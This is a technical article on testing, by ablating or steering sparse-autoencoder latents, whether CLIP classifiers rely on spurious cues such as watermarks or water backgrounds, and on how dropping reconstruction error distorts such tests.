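# Causal tests of spurious features that sparse autoencoders find in CLIP

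## What CLIP predicts, what a sparse autoencoder finds, and why finding is not enough

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in 2021, and many other groups have since trained models of the same kind. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, list image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among their uses. Such a model represents a picture as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of components, many of which people can name, such as dragons, trees or blond hair. Other components represent watermarks, written words, the water behind a bird or a person's gender, which a classifier built on CLIP should usually ignore.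 Finding such a component shows that CLIP encodes the property, but whether any prediction depends on it is a causal question. To answer it, researchers switch the component off, hold it fixed or turn it up, and check how the classifier's predictions change.

### Two encoders, two kinds of classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of the same length, the embedding. They trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs, so that the embeddings of a true pair move closer and those of mismatched pairs move apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $t$ it is

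$$\mathrm{sim}(u,t) = \frac{u \cdot t}{\|u\|\,\|t\|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

This is enough to classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort cats from dogs, someone writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat" and "a photo of a beagle", encodes both, and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. The wording matters a little. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

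A linear probe starts from the same embeddings but needs labelled images. The researcher freezes the image encoder, embeds the training images and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings and their labels. As Radford and colleagues point out, a zero-shot classifier is also linear. Both methods multiply the image embedding by one weight vector per class, but the zero-shot weights come from the text encoder and the probe's weights are learned from the labelled data.

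That difference matters for misleading cues because a probe can pick up any quirk of its training set, whereas zero-shot weights cannot reflect a quirk peculiar to a dataset that CLIP never saw. Radford and colleagues caution in a footnote that zero-shot weights can still reflect quirks the dataset shares with the web pages CLIP learned from. When they fitted a probe on ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on seven datasets of differently collected images fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations but had no confident answer.

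Most of the experiments use a vision transformer as the image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts the picture into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel picture with 32-pixel patches gives 49 of them. Each patch becomes a token, a vector of 768 numbers in the base-sized model. The network adds one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. The tokens then pass through 12 layers in the base size or 24 in the large. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, a small feed-forward network processes every token separately, and both add their results to each token's vector. After the last layer, CLIP normalises the class token and projects it to give the image embedding. A researcher can read or edit activations at any layer, on the class token or the patch tokens,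 but an edit to a patch token can affect the prediction only if later attention steps carry its effect to the class token.

### What the autoencoder does to an activation

Single coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret, because one coordinate often rises for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has coordinates, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It writes an activation $x$ as

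$$x = \sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each index $j$ refers to one latent. Its direction $v_j$ is the same for every picture, and its activation $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly it is present in a given picture. The vector $b$ is constant, and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not reproduce. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) maps 768 coordinates to 49,152 latents.

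With 64 times as many latents as coordinates there are endless ways to write the same $x$, so the training has to favour those that use few latents. One way is an L1 penalty. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j(x)|,$$

so every bit of activation has a cost and a latent stays at zero unless it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. The other common way, top-k, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, kept 64 out of 30,000. Under an L1 penalty the number varies from token to token, and it can be large: Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 active latents on a patch token, which is sparse only by comparison with 49,152.

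Neither formula contains a class label, a prediction or a human concept. Training favours a latent that helps reconstruct activations, even if nothing later in the network uses its direction. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that sparsity and nearly perpendicular directions don't guarantee that an autoencoder's latents match anything a person would recognise.

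Researchers name the latents afterwards. They run a large set of pictures through the model, rank them by $a_j$ and look at the highest-ranked ones. If the top twenty all have pale lettering stamped across the middle, they call latent $j$ "the watermark latent". Dreyer and colleagues automate the naming. They average the top pictures' embeddings from a separate small CLIP-type model, then choose the candidate label whose text embedding best fits that average after subtracting the fit of an empty prompt.

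Such names deserve some suspicion. In a large CLIP model, Dreyer and colleagues found 17,455 latents that were active often enough to judge, and for most of them the top pictures did not look much alike. Latents with stronger activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). Marking the patch where a latent peaks can also mislead, because attention has already moved information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" latent in CLIP that peaked on a patch of background floor, although tracing the activation back to the input pointed to spilled pills. They checked the first 100 latents of each layer by hand, and at layer 22 about 14% peaked away from the part of the picture that caused the activation. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard automatic metrics of interpretability correlated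 neither with one another nor with a test in which a language model predicts a latent's activations from its proposed explanation. "Watermark latent" is best read as shorthand for a latent where the pictures that activate it most strongly mostly had watermarks.

### Spurious features and the worst group

A spurious feature is an image property that correlates with a label in some data but does not define it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, that names a carton factory or a contact person there. The watermark is spurious because a cardboard box without it is still a carton. Carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, also have these watermarks.

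Average accuracy can hide a classifier's dependence on such a cue. Suppose a classifier has to tell cartons from mailboxes in 1,000 test pictures, with these invented results:

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton, watermark | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Carton, no watermark | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mailbox, watermark | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Mailbox, no watermark | 450 | 441 | 98% |

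Overall accuracy is 93.2%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of label and spurious feature, here 40%. Overall accuracy is high because 900 of the pictures follow the pattern "watermark means carton". On the 100 that break it, the classifier is right half the time. The worst group is often small, so its accuracy is noisy. Here, one more or one fewer correct picture changes it by two points.

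Gaps of this size occur in practice. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, a test set by Li and colleagues. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the images fall into eight groups. Two of the models had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with the UrbanCars result (0.05).

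### Represented, used, harmful

Suppose an autoencoder trained on CLIP has a watermark latent. One might conclude that the encoder represents the watermark, that some classifier uses it, or that this use causes errors. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

Activations are enough to show that a feature is **represented**. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) tests this carefully, though for the ordinary units of 20 ImageNet-trained networks, not for latents in CLIP. It stamps a random string of characters on copies of 998 pictures and measures how well a single unit's activation separates the stamped copies from the clean originals. The score is the chance that a random stamped picture activates the unit more than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0 is also perfect separation, because the unit then reliably activates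 less on stamped pictures. Several networks had units that separated the two sets almost perfectly. The same test works on a latent, and it is stronger evidence than a row of the latent's top pictures because the copies differ from the originals only in the stamp.

A latent could pass that test perfectly and still change no prediction. At the last layer, ignoring the final normalisation, removing the latent lowers the score of class $c$ by an amount proportional to $a_j\,(v_j \cdot t_c)$, where $t_c$ is the text embedding of the class and $v_j$ has gone through CLIP's final projection. If the latent adds equally to the scores for "carton" and "mailbox", removing it doesn't change their order. A linear probe has other weights in place of $t_c$, so the same latent may matter a great deal there. A claim that a latent is used is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classifier. Dreyer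 and colleagues found that zero-shot classification was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, which would be hard to explain if the encoder alone determined which latents are used.

Causal evidence requires an intervention on the latent, such as setting its activation to zero (zero-ablation), holding it at a chosen value (clamping) or increasing it (steering). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues for this using a toy model whose true features are known. Even when every learned direction matches a true feature, the match is only a correlation, so the paper zeroes the latent and compares the drop in the intended output with the average change in all the other outputs. If the two are about equal, the edit has done general damage and the latent's label doesn't explain the effect.

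Another test is to edit the picture. Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet, lost 26.7 points of accuracy overall and gained 40 on cartons. Zero-shot CLIP, in its large version, lost 4.4 points and gained 12 on cartons. That gain is only six pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. Over all images, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points in CLIP, against 7.56 in ResNet-50, so few of CLIP's new mistakes can have been other objects labeled as cartons. Perhaps the lettering covered part of the object. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in a CLIP of the same size trained on LAION, where the average probability of "carton" on true cartons rose by 13.76 points, compared with 1.75 in OpenAI's model. But we cannot tell from an edit to the picture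 which latent carried the effect, because the edit changes every latent that responds to the lettering.

**Harmful.** A classifier can use a spurious feature without that use causing errors. In the invented table, a classifier that relies on watermarks does very well on 900 of 1,000 pictures. The reliance causes errors only on watermarked mailboxes, which it classifies as cartons, and on cartons without watermarks, which it fails to recognise. Showing harm therefore requires accuracy for each group. None of the cartons in ImageNet's validation set has a watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. This is consistent with harm from relying on watermarks, but cartons may also just be a hard class. Attributing the errors to the watermark requires each group's accuracy before and after an intervention. If zeroing the latent raised accuracy on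 watermarked mailboxes from 40% to 70% and left the other groups unchanged, it would be fair to say that the classifier's use of the latent had caused those errors. If accuracy on watermarked cartons fell at the same time, the edit would have traded one kind of error for another.

Keeping the same classifier throughout also matters. Bykov and colleagues removed the most watermark-sensitive units from the last feature layer of one network, DenseNet-161, and then trained a new linear classifier on the remaining units, for a different set of object classes. Removing 0.5% of the units made the new classifier much less sensitive to watermarks, and removing up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy. This appears to be an easy and effective repair, but it shows only that a classifier can do without those units, not whether an existing classifier was relying on them.

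## Editing a latent, and how reconstruction error distorts the measurement

To intervene on a latent, a researcher runs an image through CLIP up to some layer, changes the activation there, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The autoencoder supplies the change, but it never reconstructs the activation exactly. If the researcher replaces the original activation with the edited reconstruction, CLIP's output changes both because the latent was edited and because the reconstruction error was left out. Leaving out the error can easily have the larger effect.

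A shorter notation helps here. Write $h$ for the activation (the previous section's $x$), $z$ for the list of all latent activations $a_j$, $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the directions $v_j$, and $e$ for the reconstruction error. Then

$$h = b + Dz + e.$$

### Four edits

An edit replaces the latent activations $z$ with new values $z'$. If only latent $j$ changes, then $D(z'-z) = (z'_j - z_j)\,v_j$, so the edit adds or subtracts a multiple of a single direction, $v_j$.

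| Edit | New activation of latent $j$ | Change to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | $-z_j v_j$ |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar z_j$, its average over a reference set | $(\bar z_j - z_j)\,v_j$ |
| Clamping | $c$, the same for every picture | $(c - z_j)\,v_j$ |
| Steering | $z_j + \alpha$, or $\gamma z_j$ | $\alpha v_j$, or $(\gamma - 1)\,z_j v_j$ |

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation are both cases of clamping. Suppose a water latent has activation 5 on a picture of a lake, 0 on a picture of a forest and 2 on average. Zero-ablation sets both activations to 0, which changes only the lake. Mean-ablation sets both to 2, which also activates the water latent on the forest, where it was inactive. After either edit, the latent can no longer help to tell the pictures apart, because its activation is the same on both. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives 7 and 2, which preserves the difference, and steering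 with $\gamma = 1.5$ gives 7.5 and 0, which widens it.

For a classifier that is linear in $h$, zero-ablation and mean-ablation differ only by the constant vector $\bar z_j v_j$, which shifts each class's score by the same amount on every picture. This shift can still change predictions in zero-shot classification, which has no offset to absorb it. If a latent is active on almost every picture, zeroing it may move many borderline pictures into one class, which the researcher could mistake for dependence on the feature. Mean-ablation avoids this problem, but its result depends on which pictures go into the mean. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which applies both ablations to language models, computes a separate mean for each task from the examples used to select the latents.

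An edit must also specify which positions to change. Joseph and colleagues steer by setting the latent to the same value on all patches. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, to compare zeroing a latent only at the position where it peaks with zeroing it at all 49 positions of the feature map. In a vision transformer, the one-position edit is the weaker test because attention may already have copied the information to other patches.

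### Keeping the error or throwing it away

Once $z'$ is chosen, there are two ways to turn it into an activation. The replacing edit decodes the new latent activations and uses the result:

$$h'_{\text{replace}} = b + Dz'.$$

The error-preserving edit starts from the original activation and adds only the difference:

$$h'_{\text{preserve}} = h + D(z' - z).$$

Substituting $h = b + Dz + e$ into the second formula gives $b + Dz' + e$, so the two results differ by exactly $e$. Relative to the original activation, the changes are

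$$h'_{\text{replace}} - h = D(z'-z) - e, \qquad h'_{\text{preserve}} - h = D(z'-z).$$

The replacing edit therefore changes the activation even when the researcher has edited nothing ($z' = z$). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the same formula and recommends it for separating a latent's effect from that of reconstruction error.

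A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A zero-shot classifier has two classes, A ("waterbird") and B ("landbird"), with text directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The picture shows a landbird in front of water. Its activation is $h = (1.0, 0.8)$, with $b = 0$, and has three parts:

- a background latent that responds to water and contributes $(0.1, 0)$,
- an object latent that contributes $(0.6, 0.8)$,
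- a reconstruction error of $(0.3, 0)$.

The class scores are then the two coordinates. CLIP would also divide by the length of $h$, but that doesn't change which class scores higher.

| Activation given to the classifier | Scores for A and B | Margin, A minus B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| Reconstruction, nothing ablated | 0.7, 0.8 | −0.1 | B |
| Background latent ablated, error dropped | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.2 | B |
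| Background latent ablated, error preserved | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | A |

The replacing edit changes the wrong answer A to the right answer B and lowers the margin by 0.4. Ablating the water latent accounts for only 0.1 of that drop. The other 0.3 comes from dropping the reconstruction error, which would have corrected the answer without any ablation. A researcher who sees only the changed answer could therefore mistakenly conclude that the water latent caused the mistake and that removing it fixed it.

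Preserving the error can mislead in the opposite direction. If the numbers in the table stay the same but the error $(0.3, 0)$ is information about water that the autoencoder failed to put into any latent, then water contributes 0.4 to the score for A, and the latent holds only a quarter of that. The error-preserving ablation gives $(0.9, 0.8)$, so the prediction stays at A and the researcher concludes that the background hardly matters. Removing all the water information would have given $(0.6, 0.8)$ and changed the prediction to B. If the autoencoder has no water latent, ablating latents one after another will never reveal that the prediction depends on water.

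This could happen because an L1 penalty shrinks latent activations as well as making them sparse, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. A latent can then point in the right direction but have too small an activation, and ablating it leaves the shortfall in the reconstruction error. An autoencoder may also split one property over several latents, or let a more specialised latent take over part of a general one's role. Ablating only the most obvious water latent then removes only part of the representation of water, but the rest is in other latents, which the researcher could ablate at the same time.

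### Using the reconstruction as the baseline

Many studies also run CLIP on the unedited reconstruction and compare the ablated run with that. In the example, the reconstruction has a margin of −0.1 and the ablated version −0.2, so the comparison correctly gives a fall of 0.1. The comparison works because class scores at the last layer are close to a linear function of the activation, so the latent contributes about the same amount with or without the reconstruction error.

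Even at the last layer, the comparison can miscount changed predictions. Suppose another picture has an original margin of 0.05, and the latent and the error contribute 0.1 and 0.3 as before. Removing the latent from the real activation lowers the margin to −0.05 and flips the prediction. The reconstruction already has a margin of −0.25, so removing the latent there doesn't change the prediction.

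In a middle layer, the sizes of the effects can also be wrong, because later layers are not linear. Suppose a later unit outputs the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 0.8, and zero otherwise. It outputs 0.2 on the original activation, and 0.1 when the latent is removed and the error kept. On the reconstruction the coordinate is 0.7, so the unit outputs zero both before and after the ablation. The latent therefore appears to have no effect on this unit when the reconstruction is the baseline, although it supplies half of the unit's output in the real network. Attention is also nonlinear, so leaving out the error can change which patches pass information to the class token. A comparison between two reconstructed runs measures how the latent affects CLIP with an autoencoder inserted, which may be a rather different model.

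### How large the error is in CLIP

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most direct measurements. They propose Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which aims to improve zero-shot classification by amplifying all the latents active on an image. For each dataset, they trained a top-k autoencoder with 3,072 latents on unlabelled class-token activations and compared several ways of using it at the last layer. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for base-sized CLIP models with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny photographs, CUB-200 has 200 bird species, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

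| Dataset and patch size | Unedited CLIP | Reconstruction alone | Amplified reconstruction | VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 61.07 | 58.22 | 62.69 | 64.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 63.96 | 63.42 | 66.81 | 68.08 |
| CUB-200, 32 | 51.76 | 48.08 | 49.41 | 52.69 |
| CUB-200, 16 | 55.06 | 51.43 | 53.28 | 56.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 32 | 56.64 | 36.33 | 39.49 | 58.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 16 | 61.08 | 54.84 | 58.81 | 62.92 |

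Reconstruction alone lowered accuracy in every row, by between half a point and 20 points. Reconstructing the class token at all layers instead lowered it in five of the six cases and raised it by 0.09 points in the sixth. For comparison, many of the effects that researchers hope to find by ablating a spurious latent are only a few points.

The amplified reconstruction multiplies every active latent by 1.5 before decoding and discards the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-100, it beat unedited CLIP by 1.62 and 2.85 points. On the other datasets, it did worse than unedited CLIP but better than plain reconstruction. On Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, it scored 17.15 points below unedited CLIP and 3.16 points above plain reconstruction. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could make the edit look either harmful or helpful.

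VS2 keeps the original activation and adds to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,Dz, \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the amplification and $\lambda$ a further scale. (It then restores the original length of the vector.) It improved on unedited CLIP in all six rows, and Chatzoudis and colleagues credit this to adding a direction in place of substituting a reconstruction. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison isn't clean. The amplified reconstruction adds half of $Dz$, whereas the best VS2 setting they report for CIFAR-100, $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, adds 1.05 times $Dz$. The two columns differ in the strength of the edit as well as in the treatment of the error.

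Nor do the gains say much about individual latents. Since $Dz = h - b - e$, the VS2 edit equals

$$h' = h + \alpha(h - b) - \alpha e,$$

and $b$ is close to the average activation. So the method mostly pushes each picture away from the average, exaggerating whatever is unusual about it. The formula also has the error coming back in with weight $\alpha$, even though $h$ itself is intact. When an edit touches all latents at once, a bad reconstruction spoils the edit.

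Chatzoudis and colleagues measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared length of the error divided by the squared distance of the activation from the mean. One autoencoder trained on all three datasets together left about 21% unexplained on CIFAR-100, where VS2 gained 3.56 and 4.26 points with the two CLIP models. On CUB-200 it left 193% unexplained, which is worse than always guessing the mean, and VS2 lost 2.95 and 5.84 points. Because the measure uses squared lengths, even 21% unexplained means that the error's length is about 46% of the activation's distance from the mean.

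They also tried skipping the edit on badly reconstructed pictures. On a dataset of aircraft, VS2 with the shared autoencoder cut accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%, and their strictest threshold blocked the edit on every picture, which restored the original accuracy. The filter failed on satellite photographs, where accuracy was 31.61% without any edit, 30.76% with VS2 and 30.39% with the strictest threshold. A large reconstruction error is a fair warning sign, but a small one can still lie in a direction that affects the classifier's output.

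### What "loss recovered" hides

Most papers on autoencoders summarise this damage with a different number, the percentage of loss recovered. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With $L$ for the original loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ for the loss with reconstructed activations and $L_0$ for the loss with those activations set to zero, it is

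$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

The percentage of loss recovered is inflated when zeroing the activations produces a very high loss. In the appendix to their steering paper, Joseph and colleagues list an autoencoder for the output of the feed-forward step in CLIP's second layer. Replacing that output with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss from 3.414 to 4.521, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct class falls to about a third of what it was. The reported loss recovered is still 91.42%, because zeroing the output gives a loss of 16.305. Guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give a loss of only $\ln 1000 = 6.908$. With that as the reference point, the autoencoder would recover about 68%.

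A less sparse autoencoder at the same place lowers the loss to 3.477, but it uses an average of 1,479 active latents per token, nearly twice the number of coordinates it decomposes. Improving reconstruction this way has a drawback for causal tests, because each latent carries a smaller share of the activation.

The opposite problem affects their top-k autoencoders. For these the original loss is 6.762, the reconstructed loss is 6.762 and the zeroed loss is 6.908, so the table reports 100% recovered at every layer listed. But 6.762 is already very near the loss from guessing. The calculation probably used raw cosine similarities, without the factor of up to 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies them before turning them into probabilities. A loss of 6.762 would then mean that the correct class's cosine similarity is roughly 0.15 above the average class's. Reconstruction could preserve that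 average gap and still change the predicted class for many pictures, because the prediction depends on the gap to the closest rival class. Accuracy before and after reconstruction would be more informative.

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source interpretability toolkit, reports that reconstruction can even lower the loss. With top-k autoencoders on the class token, this happens in CLIP's last five layers, most strongly in the last, where 103% of the loss is "recovered". The loss there falls only from 6.7622 to 6.7578, so the typical probability of the correct class, which is tiny, rises by less than half a per cent in relative terms. An autoencoder for the last feed-forward output scores 136%, but zeroing that whole output raises the loss by only 0.006, and dividing by so small a number turns an improvement of about 0.003 into a large percentage.

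The effect is more convincing in DINO, a vision transformer trained without text, because its loss is far below that of guessing. Reconstruction lowered DINO's loss at five of the 12 layers, from 1.885 to 1.869 in the best case, and raised it at the others, to as much as 2.006. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may remove noise, but say that the mechanism remains unclear. The effect can mislead anyone trying to repair a bias, because at a layer where reconstruction alone helps, an edit that replaces the activation with its reconstruction may raise accuracy whichever latent is switched off, or even if none is.

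In the Prisma tables, autoencoders trained only on patch tokens score 100% after the last layer. If the test replaced only patch tokens, any autoencoder would have scored 100% there, because no attention step remains to carry a change from the patches to the class token.

### Replacing more of the network

Tests that replace several layers at once show where in CLIP reconstruction errors do the most harm. They use transcoders, which are sparse networks related to autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, so it can replace the step. A cross-layer transcoder also uses latents from earlier layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds on CLIP's true activations. They then ran the transcoders in sequence, so that each one's input included the errors of those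 before it.

On CIFAR-100, with 32-pixel patches and a baseline accuracy of 61.65%, the cross-layer transcoders gave these results:

| Feed-forward steps replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 61.39 | 61.20 |
| Last five layers | 61.86 | 62.08 |
| All 12 layers | 61.74 | 51.12 |

Ordinary transcoders followed the same pattern, with 53.89% accuracy when they replaced everything. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, full replacement with cross-layer transcoders lowered accuracy from 80.42% to 68.90%, but accuracy was 80.86% when the replacement affected only the class token. The drop comes from patch tokens in early layers, where errors have many later steps to spread through. The transcoders explained about 90% of the variance on average across the network, dipping to about 86% in the late-middle layers, so fairly good reconstruction at each layer was not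 enough to preserve accuracy under full replacement.

These figures are compatible with the losses from reconstruction in the VS2 study, because a transcoder replaces only what one step adds to a token, while an autoencoder applied to the token replaces everything the network has accumulated in it up to that point. Stable accuracy is also a loose criterion, because newly correct classifications can offset new errors.

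Errors also accumulate when researchers steer at several layers. VS2 with 16-pixel patches reached 68.08% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it edited only the last layer and 65.72% when it edited the last two. Editing the last three reduced accuracy to 59.36%, below that of unedited CLIP. Each edit kept the original activation, so some of the damage may come from combining strong edits rather than from reconstruction.

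### The error is not random noise

Dropping the reconstruction error may push the results in a particular direction as well as blur them, because work on language models suggests that the error isn't plain noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts a finding by Wes Gurnee (2024) that inserting a reconstruction raised a language model's loss more than a random change of the same size did. Gurnee took this as a sign that the errors were pathological. Two follow-up studies replaced the random change with one in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. Models seem to tolerate changes in arbitrary directions quite well but to be more sensitive along directions that real inputs occupy. Reconstruction errors may therefore be no more damaging than other realistic changes of the same size, but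 they are still more damaging than random noise.

Engels and colleagues took about 247,000 activations from three language models and fitted a linear map from each activation to its reconstruction error. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They checked whether the map was merely undoing the shrinkage of latent activations and found that it mostly wasn't. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger autoencoders tended to have large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues think that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned, and that the rest contains fewer of them.

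None of this was measured in CLIP. If it carries over, the reverse case in the worked example is a realistic concern, because the reconstruction error could contain a water or watermark cue that a linear classifier can read.

### Controls for an ablation

A careful test keeps the error and also reports the effect of reconstruction alone, because keeping the error can sometimes create an effect that the feature itself doesn't have. Suppose the classifier responds only to the second coordinate, water appears only in the first, and the autoencoder has learned a slightly tilted water direction, $(1, 0.2)$. For $h = (1, 0)$, the reconstruction is $(1, 0.2)$ and the error is $(0, -0.2)$, which cancels the tilt. Ablating the latent while keeping the error leaves $(0, -0.2)$, so the classifier's output changes even though water never influenced it. Reconstruction alone moves the output by 0.2 in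 the other direction, which is a sign of the problem.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related counterexample from language models, in which an edit changed the answer through a route that the unedited model did not use. They also point out the converse, that a network with a backup route may not need a feature it normally uses, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the feature was unused.

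Random latents are the next comparison, but they are useful only if ablating them has some effect. In a top-k autoencoder with 64 of 49,152 latents active, a randomly chosen latent has about a 0.13% chance of being active on a given token, so zeroing it usually changes nothing. This fits the random ablations by Joseph and colleagues, which mostly left accuracy exactly at its baseline. Their result also suggests that their edits kept the reconstruction error, since an edit that dropped the error would probably have changed accuracy whichever latents were ablated. A fairer control ablates the same number of latents as the suspected set, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly on the same pictures and tokens. If all the directions have unit length, ablating either of two equally active latents changes $h$ by the same distance. For groups of latents, it is better to compare the length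 of the total change, because overlapping directions can add up or cancel.

Recording more than accuracy also helps. In the worked example, the error-preserving ablation changed no prediction, but measuring the margin would have shown the fall of 0.1. The aircraft study, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, measures the score and probability of the true class, the margin, the confidence in the original answer and whether the answer changes. It also includes random-latent and reconstruction-only runs for comparison.

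When an ablation has little or no effect, the cue may still be present in the reconstruction error $e$. A researcher can test this by training a linear probe to tell water from land using only $e$, computed for a set of labelled pictures, and then testing the probe on new pictures. If the probe does no better than guessing, the error is less likely to contain much of the cue, at least in linear form. If it does well, the classifier could still be using information about water in the error, so the ablation has not shown that the classifier ignores water. To find out whether the classifier uses that information, the researcher has to remove the probe's direction from $e$ and see whether predictions change, with a random direction as the control.

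Even after these checks, and with the error preserved, the edited activation may be unlike anything CLIP produces on a real picture, especially if the researcher clamps a latent far above its usual values. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) shows that language models can respond differently to such activations. It compares artificial activations built from latents with real ones from an early layer of GPT-2. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, where small changes have little effect on the last layer. The plateau was less pronounced around the artificial activations, even when they copied the latents' frequencies and much of their geometry from real examples. An ablation changes far less, since it keeps the rest of a real activation, but the effect of a large edit could reflect CLIP's reaction to unusual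 activations more than its response to water.

One precaution is to use replacement values that occur naturally. To test a water latent on a picture of a landbird over water, the researcher could give it the activation it has on a similar landbird photographed on land. Even with a realistic value for that latent, the combination with all the other latents may still be unlike any that CLIP's training images produced, because waves, reflections and the horizon probably have their own latents, which the edit leaves unchanged.

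## Choosing which latents to test

A researcher has to find a water latent before changing its activation. The autoencoder of Joseph and colleagues has 49,152 latents, and ablating each one on 1,000 pictures would take about 49 million partial runs of CLIP. Researchers therefore rank the latents first and ablate only those near the top. Some rankings are based on how a latent's activation varies with the spurious attribute, such as water in the background, and others on an estimate of how much the classifier's output would change without the latent. A latent that ranks too low is never ablated, so the test can't show whether the classifier depends on it.

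### Ranking by activation

The simplest score is a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_j = \bar a_j^{\,\text{water}} - \bar a_j^{\,\text{no water}}.$$

Correlation also measures how a latent's activation varies with the presence of water, but it divides out the scale, so a weak but reliable latent can outrank a strong but erratic one. A third option is to train a linear probe to detect water from all the latents at once, then rank the latents by their probe weights. If several latents carry the same information, the probe may split the weight among them or give most of it to one.

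Joseph and colleagues used activations to match latents in CLIP to blond hair, to land and water backgrounds, and to written text. A researcher with no particular attribute in mind can rank latents by activation size alone. Dreyer and colleagues did this in a large CLIP model, keeping latents whose activation averaged more than 3.0 over their top 20 pictures and whose pictures matched none of the object names in a long ImageNet list. They found latents for image captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". They used activation as a stand-in for importance because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but they note that a highly active latent may not matter for a given output.

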